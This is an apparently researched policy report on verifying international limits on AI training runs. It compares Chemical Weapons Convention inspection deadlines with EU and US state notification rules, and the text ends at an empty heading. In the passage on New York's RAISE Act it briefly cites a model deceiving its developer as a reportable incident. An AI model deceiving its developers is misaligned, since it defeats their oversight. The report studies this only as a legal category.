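# Can international inspections routed through governments catch AI training runs in time?

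## Who notifies whom, and what a training run is

In arms control, verification means checking that the other parties to a treaty are keeping to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does much of this checking for chemical weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does much of it for nuclear material. Researchers are now working out what a similar arrangement would look like for artificial intelligence. Many of them start from the training run, the continuous computation that produces an AI model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the finished model. An agreement would cap the largest runs or require developers to declare them beforehand, and inspectors would look for runs that break the rule.

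No international agreement restricting AI training is in force. Under a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties would not trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review that draws on 18 expert interviews, similarly argues that a state holding back alone may fall behind a rival that does not. Many of the ideal technical checks do not exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. Verification would then depend heavily on the inspectors and how fast they can reach the sites.

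Inspections must be fast enough to meet a standard that arms controllers call timely detection, which means detecting a violation early enough for a response to prevent the gain the violator sought. Inspectors have only as long as the computation lasts to detect a training run. Under most treaties, they must also go through a country's government to visit a suspicious building there.

### The chain through the state

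The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a close existing model because it covers private industry as well as military sites. Notices to the treaty's inspectorate and inspectors' visits to firms both go through national governments. Each member country has a national authority, the office that handles the treaty's declarations, notices and inspections at home. In Britain this is a team in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

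A firm reports to its national authority, which reports to the OPCW. In the UK, the Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority collects information on certain toxic chemicals from companies, universities and other bodies and declares it to the OPCW. Whether inspectors may visit a plant depends on the quantity of chemicals involved. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the authority's guide for British firms, puts the threshold at 200 metric tons a year for chemicals with large commercial uses and at 10 kilograms for some of the more dangerous ones. The OPCW then picks declared sites for routine inspection using an algorithm based on the risk a plant presents and the date of the last visit.

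The OPCW notifies the government of an inspection, and the government notifies the firm. The British authority telephones the company as soon as the notice arrives. Its officials meet the inspectors at one of six airports, where they check that the OPCW's Director-General has signed the inspection mandate, compare the inspectors' United Nations passports with the notice, and check their equipment against an approved list. They then escort the team to the plant, where two officials and a technical adviser from a government defence laboratory usually stay for the whole inspection. The company starts by briefing the inspectors, who arrive knowing little or nothing about the site. The escorts also help the company with managed access, meaning access under negotiated limits, such as covered equipment or closed rooms, that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

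Challenge inspections cover undeclared sites, and any party may request one at short notice anywhere in another party's territory. According to the British guide, no state had ever requested one.

The convention sets time limits for many of these steps, but the guide describes a country that wants its inspections to succeed. A government with something to hide would be involved at the same points, from the first telephone call to the trip to the plant with the inspectors.

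### Why governments stand in the middle

A treaty binds the states that join it, so a chemical company or an AI developer has no duty to the inspectorate until a national law creates one. According to the OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on what each country does at home because verification is intrusive and covers private enterprises as well as government facilities. Article VII requires every party to pass laws that forbid people and companies to do what the treaty prohibits. The NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains, for Indian industry, that these prohibitions must be part of national criminal law under the same article. Britain did this with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Paragraph 4 of the article also requires each party to have a national authority, and the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) was written for these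 authorities.

An inspectorate has no police or courts and controls no borders, so if a firm refuses to let inspectors in, only the firm's own government can lawfully force it to.

Governments also want to stand between inspectors and companies for their own protection. The British authority's listed aims include satisfying the inspectors' legitimate requirements, safeguarding company secrets and keeping the inspectors within the convention's limits. How well national authorities do these jobs varies a great deal, because each state decides the size and powers of its own. The OPCW accepts that in a country with little chemical industry, the authority may be one or two people in a ministry.

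Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) sketches a comparable structure for AI. The United States and China would agree to make developers declare any training run above a set size and to forbid undeclared runs of that size. National law would bind laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters, and require them to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong. Under the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, developers would notify either their host government or a designated international body before training. Companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before letting the developer use their machines.

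### What a run uses and what it leaves

Training begins with a model whose weights are more or less random. The chips feed it data, typically text, and measure the error in its predictions. They adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeat this an enormous number of times. Training the largest models takes time and thousands of specialised chips. The chips work on the same set of weights at once, so they need fast connections to each other as well as electricity and cooling.

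The UN board's case for checking computing power, or "compute", rests on these physical needs. Frontier models need compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are hard to hide. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical, so a government can withhold them, and the computation they do can be counted. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC. Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event", one that can produce evidence before the model is finished. But he also points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes, so chip activity alone doesn't show what a cluster is being used for.

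A training run occupies a cluster of chips, but the weights it produces fit on ordinary storage drives. Anyone who holds them can copy them and run the model on other chips in another country. Once the run ends, the cluster goes back to other work. Logs and power records may show that a run took place, but closing the data centre at that point would not stop anyone who has the weights from using the model.

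A compute threshold is a limit on the arithmetic operations used in training, above which a rule applies. Leaving aside the time that chips spend idle or waiting for each other, the count is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, both round numbers for illustration. A cluster of 25,000 such chips reaches the threshold in about 46 days, and a cluster of 100,000 reaches it in under 12. The owner of the chips can therefore shorten a run by using more of them, without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

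The time inspectors have also depends on what the rule forbids. If developers must declare large runs in advance, an undeclared run breaks the rule from the first day, and inspectors have the whole run to detect it. Under a cap alone, a developer breaks the rule only when the run's total compute passes the limit, so a run that stops slightly above it leaves inspectors almost no time before the model is finished.

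Thresholds also become less reliable as algorithms improve, because developers can get more capability from the same amount of computation. A run that complies may then produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that developers can split a run across firms or jurisdictions, and that some newer gains come from letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, which requires no new training run. He still defends training compute as something to monitor in the near term, but thinks it will fail as a permanent proxy for capability.

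### The politics at the end of 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, are talking about AI, though not about anything as far-reaching as inspections. They held a first round of official talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. A new dialogue came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. China announced it as a formal outcome, but the United States had not issued a parallel statement by the time the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* was written some weeks later, according to that paper.

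The United States and China have since held a first dialogue on AI. It took place in September as part of their trade talks, China's commerce ministry announced in the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, the White House published a fact sheet on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel for reporting serious incidents. China's official account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes both. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

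Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. After the summit, Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has announced anything that would limit a training run or let in an inspector.

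In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies called for something stronger by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By September more than 1,300 had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Bessent's answer that month was "We can't pause", because the Chinese would not. China's state broadcaster wrote in a post, which many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks, that Washington must first prove that any rules work on its own companies. Both complaints are about whether the other government would bind its own firms, which is the middle of the chain.

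Some proposals therefore start with domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would have the United States regulate its own companies first, with outside auditors working inside them, and extend the system abroad later. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, sorts the possible checks into oversight, technical proofs and monitoring built into infrastructure. It concludes that all of these need more research and testing, and engagement from public authorities.

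Inspecting AI training through governments would require a national authority in both the United States and China, and neither exists. According to the Asia Society, neither country has an agency with both the technical skill to evaluate frontier models and the power to make decisions about them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading companies' models under voluntary arrangements, but it cannot license or stop a release. In China, several ministries and security bodies share responsibility, and none is clearly empowered to evaluate models.

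### What the two sides disagree about

Defenders of the state-routed chain can point out that states have accepted this kind of arrangement. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. This was not their only disagreement, but the comprehensive ban failed, and the treaty of that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. A demand for deeper access can therefore prevent any agreement. Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an inspector who can confirm that a run stayed under the threshold may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. The chain can also begin before a run starts, since chips and power have to be in place first. If cloud companies refuse to serve anyone without a notice on file, some forbidden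 runs will never begin.

Critics' first objection is that a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Daley, who argues both sides, writes that a system which catches a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Each step in the notification chain takes time, and officials of the suspected government carry out several of them. NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, predicts that Chinese officials would make sure treaty rules went unenforced at home, and compares this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. No AI treaty is in force, so the prediction can't be tested, but the chain depends on its being wrong. Advance notice also helps a cheat more here than in chemical inspections, because an operator can stop a training run and switch the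 same chips to answering customers' questions before inspectors land. Some proposals therefore call for standing direct access, a permanent right to enter a site without a new request to its government, and for pre-positioned monitoring, meaning sensors, logs or network recorders that run all the time from before any suspicion arises.

Whether inspectors arrive in time depends largely on how long they need to get there once something looks wrong, and how much of the run is left at that point. Suppose the chain from suspicion to inspection takes three weeks. That is fast enough for a 90-day run that draws suspicion in its first week. But if the run lasts 30 days and nobody suspects it until day 10, the inspectors arrive the day after it ends.

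## Access deadlines under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The three weeks in that example were made up, but the Chemical Weapons Convention sets real deadlines for its inspections, most of them in hours. They show how long a state-routed inspection takes when everyone follows the rules. The deadlines for challenge inspections, which nobody has tested in practice, matter most here because a forbidden training run would probably be in an undeclared building.

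### Asking for an explanation first

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of cheating can ask it questions, and should try this before requesting an inspection whenever possible. A government questioned directly must answer within 10 days. The suspicious government can also send its question through the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that supervises the OPCW. The Council has 24 hours to pass the question on, the suspected government has 10 days to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to deliver the reply, so one exchange can take 12 days.

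If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask the Council to seek a fuller one. The Council can also ask the Director-General to assemble experts to study the evidence, but Article IX sets no deadline for their report. The requesting state can call for a special session of the Conference, where all member states meet, if its doubt remains after 60 days or if it considers the matter urgent.

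A state can request a challenge inspection without first asking for clarification. A government worried about an activity that will end within a few weeks has good reason to go straight to the inspection, because asking questions takes time and alerts the suspected state. But a state that skips the questions may look hasty to the Council, which can stop its request.

### The request and the veto

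A state that wants a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must name the country and a point of entry, which is an airport or other arrival point that the country has designated in advance. It must also give the size and type of the site, the suspected violation, and the information behind the suspicion. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, requires the Director-General to acknowledge the request within an hour. The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, but must provide it in time for the Director-General to notify the suspected government 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry.

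The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and only by a vote of three-quarters of all its members. Neither government in the dispute may vote. Stopping the inspection takes 31 votes from the 41 members, so abstaining or missing the meeting has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed. If both governments hold seats, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or are absent.

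This rule was a compromise, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United States and others wanted inspections to follow automatically from a request. The analysis concludes that the short time and the large majority could make an inspection hard to stop.

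Preparations continue while the Council deliberates. The Council's 12 hours can overlap with the 12 hours' notice to the suspected government, so in theory inspectors could land half a day after the request. The treaty doesn't guarantee this, because it requires the Director-General to send the team as soon as possible but sets no deadline in hours. According to the US analysis, notice to the suspected government may also come days after the request. A suspected government with a seat on the Council has an advantage because it sees the request as soon as the other members do, even if the address is still missing.

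### From the airport to the fence

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to complete some of the paperwork long before an inspection. Under the *General Rules of Verification*, Part II of the convention's Verification Annex, each state issues inspectors visas that last at least two years and gives the OPCW a standing clearance number for its aircraft. It must also designate enough points of entry for inspectors to reach any site in the country within 12 hours from at least one of them. A state may reject individual inspectors in advance, but once notified of an inspection it can't seek to remove anyone on the team. It must acknowledge the notice within an hour.

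The main deadlines run from hour 0, when the inspection team reaches the point of entry. By hour 12, the inspected state must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site by land, air or water. By hour 24, it must either accept the perimeter the requesting state has drawn around the site or propose another. By hour 36, it must have brought the inspectors to the site, where they take over monitoring the exits.

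An argument about the perimeter can use up most of the available time. The requesting state marks the perimeter on a diagram, at least 10 metres outside any building and without cutting through existing security fences. The government can propose an alternative, which must contain the entire requested perimeter and should run close to it. According to the US analysis, the word "should" leaves the government free to draw the line anywhere, as long as the requested area is inside. If the inspectors reject the alternative, both sides go to the site anyway and negotiate there. If they have not agreed after 72 hours, the government's line becomes final.

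During those 72 hours, the inspectors may work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, where they can point instruments inward and take samples of air, soil and effluent. They may also inspect vehicles leaving the site, within limits that protect secrets. They may not search people leaving the site or their private cars.

These rules suit chemical weapons because moving a stock of chemicals takes a lorry, and production may leave residues in the soil or waste water. The weights of an AI model can be sent over a network or carried out on a pocket-sized drive. An AI treaty could borrow the timetable, but exit monitoring would have to cover data connections as well as gates, and perhaps begin before the inspectors arrived.

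The government must let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter by hour 108, which allows 36 hours to bring them to the site and 72 hours to negotiate the perimeter. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the government agrees.

### What the inspectors may see

Inspectors inside the perimeter still have to negotiate access to each building and room, under the rules of managed access. The treaty lists measures a government may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off data displays. The government can ask the inspectors to choose a given number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. In exceptional cases it can let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

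The inspected government must allow the greatest degree of access it can, though it may take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also protect national security, but it can't use these provisions to hide a violation. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

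An agreement on AI training would need to revise this list. Computers are incidental to most suspicions about a chemical plant, so inspectors lose little if someone covers them up. In a data centre, inspectors come to see the computers, and they would learn almost nothing about what the chips had been doing if they could only look at covered racks and blank screens. A government could not properly claim that the machines were unrelated to the suspicion. It could still argue about which racks, logs and network equipment were related, and every hour of argument after the inspection began would count against the 84 hours.

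### Adding up the hours

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which escorts inspectors around American firms, set out the timetable for companies in bulletin CWC-010, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The table below follows that bulletin and counts hours from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, so notice is given at minus 12 hours. The last two rows add those 12 hours to the bulletin's figures.

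| Latest hour for each step | Declared site, requested perimeter accepted | Declared site, alternative accepted at point of entry | Undeclared site, requested perimeter accepted | Undeclared site, alternative accepted at point of entry | Undeclared site, alternative not accepted at point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the government | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Inspectors reach point of entry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
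| Government starts monitoring exits | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Inspectors reach site and monitor exits | 24 | 36 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Final perimeter settled | 24 | 36 | 24 | 36 | 108 |
| Inspection starts | 27 | 39 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 123 | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| Total from notice to start | 39 | 51 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Total from notice to end | 123 | 135 | 204 | 204 | 204 |

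The columns differ in whether the site counts as declared and in how the two sides settle the perimeter. The sites that count as declared are chemical weapons facilities and the plants that a state has declared for making or handling chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules. The rules for undeclared sites apply to other declared plants that make organic chemicals and to the land around a declared plant.

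At a declared site, the company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours before the inspection starts, which gives the 27 and 39 hours in the first two columns. At an undeclared site, the inspection may start as late as hour 108, whichever perimeter the two sides use. A government that accepts the requested perimeter on the first day can still spend the following days negotiating over what the inspectors will see inside it.

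The third column gives hour 24 for the inspectors' arrival at an undeclared site, but the treaty and the bulletin's text both allow 36 hours. The error doesn't affect the totals. For an undeclared site, 12 hours of notice plus 108 hours make 120 hours, or five days, from notice to the start of the inspection. The inspection ends 84 hours later, 204 hours (eight and a half days) after notice.

These totals assume that the OPCW gives the shortest notice the treaty permits. Longer notice would increase the total, but the inspectorate decides that, not the suspected government. The government can move faster than the table shows, since nearly all the other figures are upper limits. A government that wanted to clear its name could let inspectors into the building on the day they landed.

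The reports take longer than the inspection. The inspectors have 72 hours after returning to their office to send the Director-General a preliminary report. The inspected government receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final version follows within 30 days of the end, or up to 38 and a half days after the notice.

The requesting government need not wait for it. It may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings as they work. The observer can also call the requesting state's embassy at any time. According to the US analysis, the treaty doesn't make the Council the judge of whether a violation took place. The United States and others wanted each state to decide that for itself, so a government that trusts its observer could respond before the inspectors leave.

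### Notice for routine inspections

Routine inspections of declared industry give firms more warning. In the treaty text published by the OPCW, the notice period depends on which schedule a plant's chemicals are on. For Schedule 2 plants, the inspectorate must notify the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the plant site. For Schedule 3 plants, and for plants that make other organic chemicals, the minimum is 120 hours. Inspections last up to 96 hours at Schedule 2 plants and up to 24 hours at the others, unless the two sides agree to extend them.

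Notice is shorter for Schedule 1 chemicals, which states may make only in small amounts for research, medicine or protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, duration and frequency of inspections*, the US government receives notice of a routine visit to a Schedule 1 facility at least 24 hours before the inspectors enter the country, or 72 hours for the first visit.

The owner of a Schedule 3 plant thus has at least 120 hours to prepare before inspectors arrive. In a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, 120 hours is instead the most time the owner has before inspectors enter, if the OPCW gives the minimum notice, and they may reach the fence within 48 hours.

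Routine visits are also rare by design. No Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant site receives more than two a year. A country's Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants together receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites would have up to eight inspections a year. One with 340 sites would reach the maximum of 20, so if every site had the same chance of a visit, each could expect one about every 17 years.

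A firm can clean up a lot in five days, but inspectors also check records of past activity. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, an American plant must show them the records behind its declarations, going back to the beginning of the previous calendar year, as well as records of how declared chemicals moved into, around and out of the site. Long notice does less damage when inspectors are comparing a declaration with a year or two of paperwork than it would if they hoped to find an undeclared activity while it was still going on.

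### What American law adds

Each country's laws determine how its government gets inspectors into a private company's site, and under the American rules this can take many steps.

Before an inspection, the US national authority must send written notice to the site's owner and to whoever runs the site. Under the US Code, it must send notice of a routine inspection within six hours of being notified by the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. Challenge inspections are more urgent, but the law sets no fixed deadline for their notice, and the national authority may send it at any time it considers appropriate. This notice must also include the evidence or reasons supplied by the state that requested the inspection, so the company learns what that state suspects.

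The company then has four hours to say whether it consents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. The Commerce Department can offer a free advance team to help the company prepare. Under the US Code, an owner or operator may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a warrant.

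For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough. A judge must issue it promptly once the government has sworn, among other things, that the treaty is in force, that the site is subject to inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. With the minimum 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant, 38 hours remain to get the warrant before the inspectors arrive, after six hours for passing on the notice and four for the company's answer.

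A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the law that implements the convention, and it must describe the place and the things to be searched. The judge hears the government without the company present, unless the government asks otherwise. The law requires judges to act promptly on administrative warrants but not on these. Much of the evidence would come from the requesting state, which may be reluctant to give intelligence to a foreign court. If the judge is not persuaded, the 108 hours could run out while the inspectors wait outside. The government could then cite the treaty's allowance for constitutional rules on searches, but it would still have to offer the inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion.

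The American statute also makes it unlawful, and possibly a crime, to wilfully refuse or delay an authorised inspection, so a company can't lawfully resist a warrant. But the President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention gives governments no such power. Article IX requires each state to permit challenge inspections and lets it protect its security through managed access. A president who used the exception would put the country in breach of the treaty while complying with American law. A data centre that trains frontier models would be an obvious candidate for the exception.

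National law also governs the clarification requests that a state may make before an inspection. If another state asks the United States for clarification, a company that receives a written request from the Commerce Department has five working days to supply what it knows. That uses up most of the 10 days the treaty gives the United States to respond.

### Who starts the clock

If governments keep to the deadlines, the formal process from notice to entry takes at most five days. The American warrant procedure is the clearest possible source of delay. The process begins only when a member state requests a challenge inspection under Article IX. The OPCW itself chooses which declared plants to visit routinely, but an inspector who became suspicious of an undeclared building could not order a challenge inspection.

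Before requesting an inspection, a state must gather evidence to support the request and identify the site as closely as it can, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second. States must also refrain from unfounded requests. If the Council concludes that a request was an abuse, it must consider whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost. These conditions protect governments from harassment, but they also give a cautious government reasons to wait for better intelligence.

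The convention does not limit how long a state can wait between suspecting a violation and requesting an inspection. A state might request one the day after a satellite photograph raised its suspicions, or it might first spend two months checking the photograph and consulting its allies. The same 12 hours' notice and 108-hour deadline for access would apply in either case.

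## When governments learn of a training run

States would have less need of satellite photographs to detect large training runs if developers had to announce them. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and all of these laws require developers to report to an authority. Only the EU's law requires developers to report the mere fact that a model has passed a compute threshold, and a developer can comply with it and still finish the run before reporting it.

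### The European Union's two weeks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models might cause. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The current text of Article 52, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks begin when the model passes the threshold, or earlier if "it becomes known that it will be met".

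The law doesn't define when a company knows that its training will pass the compute threshold. Companies have to plan training on this scale and set aside chips in advance, so according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, which is the main run that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should keep tracking its compute use and notify the Commission once it knows the total will pass the threshold. The notice must state the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

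A provider has to make its estimate before the run, but it can send its notice afterward. If it finishes the estimate on a Monday and starts training on Tuesday, the notice could come 13 days into the run. The words "without delay" should mean an earlier notice, but Article 52 doesn't require the provider to wait until the notice arrives or gets a reply before it starts training. The guidelines also aren't binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority.

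Honest estimates can also be wrong. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.17 × 10^25. The total must include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, but a provider may leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the compute used to train a "parent" model, whose outputs help to train another model.

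These notices go straight to the Commission, which has sole power to enforce this part of the act and does so through its AI Office. A French developer doesn't have to go through the French government, because EU regulations bind companies directly. An international inspectorate could receive notices straight from companies only if national laws required it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate its model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it can also demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against the model's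 risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

Most of these powers serve to make a model safe for sale in Europe, and notice two weeks into a run is early enough for that. Enforcing a treaty that forbids the run itself would require earlier notice. The AI Act also applies to providers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a developer that keeps its model off that market has nothing to report, however large the run.

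### A run that ends before its notice

The Commission's guidelines estimate compute as the usual product of number of chips, speed and time, but they multiply each chip's peak speed by its average utilisation, the share of that speed the run uses.

In one example, the Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that training runs at half that speed. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 of these chips does about 4.9 × 10^18 operations a second and passes the EU threshold in a little over 23 days.

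Suppose the firm plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations, which takes 21 days. Its estimate is below the threshold, so it notifies nobody. On day 21 the model is still improving, and the firm decides to continue to 1.4 × 10^25.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts |
| 21 | The firm decides to extend the run and now knows it will pass the threshold |
| 23 | The run passes 10^25 operations |
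| 33 | The run ends |
| 35 | Notice is due, counting two weeks from the decision |
| 37 | Notice is due, counting two weeks from the crossing |

Even on the stricter count, the Commission may lawfully learn of the run two days after it ends. If an inspectorate received the notice at that moment and its inspectors took the five days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a challenge inspection, they would enter the building on day 40, a week after the run ended.

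A firm with 100,000 of these chips would pass the threshold in just over two days, so it should be able to foresee crossing it. The Commission would expect the firm to notify it within two weeks of estimating the run's compute. But if the firm made that estimate just before the run and used the full two weeks, the cluster would do about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold, before the notice was due.

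The EU threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A low threshold helps with timing because a large run reaches it early. But it also produces more notices, most of them about models well behind the frontier, and officials have to pick out the ones that matter.

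### What the American states ask for

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. None of the three requires developers to report that a run has started or crossed the threshold.

California's SB 53 came first. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law covers companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company can therefore fall under the law on the first day of a run without having to tell California that the run has begun.

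New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), requires a report on each new frontier model by the time the developer releases it, a deadline that falls after the model has been trained. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but these are events such as a theft of weights that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Training a very large model does not count. For a model that a company keeps to itself, the most regular source of information is a summary of risks from internal use, normally due every three months, and a company could start and finish a run between two summaries.

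The part of the RAISE Act closest to requiring advance notice of a training run is its section on disclosure statements, which bars large developers from developing a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the company normally renews it every two years. A company with a current statement can train any number of models. The state office that runs the scheme can decide what else the form must contain and can consider additional reporting requirements, so New York might be able to require notice of individual runs without a new statute.

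In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. An auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules in training a model, but perhaps not until a year after the run. The law also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and, from 2027, requires a disclosure statement like New York's.

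### Washington and Beijing

The US federal government once came closer to asking for advance notice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models above 10^26 operations, including training they had only planned. It also covered companies with very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. Only runs planned and started between two reports would have escaped advance notice. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final. The voluntary testing arrangements that the Asia Society described in 2026 do not require companies to announce runs.

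China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if they offer services to the public that could influence public opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without making this filing.

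### How chemical firms declare their plans

Chemical firms have worked under stricter rules for almost three decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state must tell the OPCW what its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants expect to do in a calendar year at least 60 days before that year begins. For Schedule 2 plants, this includes when they expect to make, process or use the chemicals. If a firm later adds an activity, its government must declare the addition at least five days before the activity starts. For Schedule 1 facilities, the state must declare plans 90 days before the year begins and any new facility 180 days before it starts work.

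These declarations pass through the national authority, which needs time to process them. American firms must report an added activity to the Commerce Department 15 days before it begins, so the government has 10 days to check the report and forward it. The OPCW still gets five days' notice. The EU's rule lets a developer wait until two weeks after it knows about a model, so notice can come 19 days later than the OPCW's, relative to the start of the work.

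The chemical rules have gaps. Plants that make only unscheduled organic chemicals don't have to declare their plans, and a firm making a banned weapon will not declare anything. The requirement to declare still helps against such a firm, because undeclared production of a scheduled chemical above the reporting limit is itself a violation. Inspectors who find it don't have to prove that anyone meant to build a weapon.

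AI developers could probably meet a similar deadline. The Commission argues for early estimates on the grounds that a company has to plan a large run and reserve the chips before it begins, so the information already exists. Annual forecasts would be less useful than in the chemical industry because AI developers change their plans more often, so the five-day rule for added activities is a better model.

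### Bringing the notice forward

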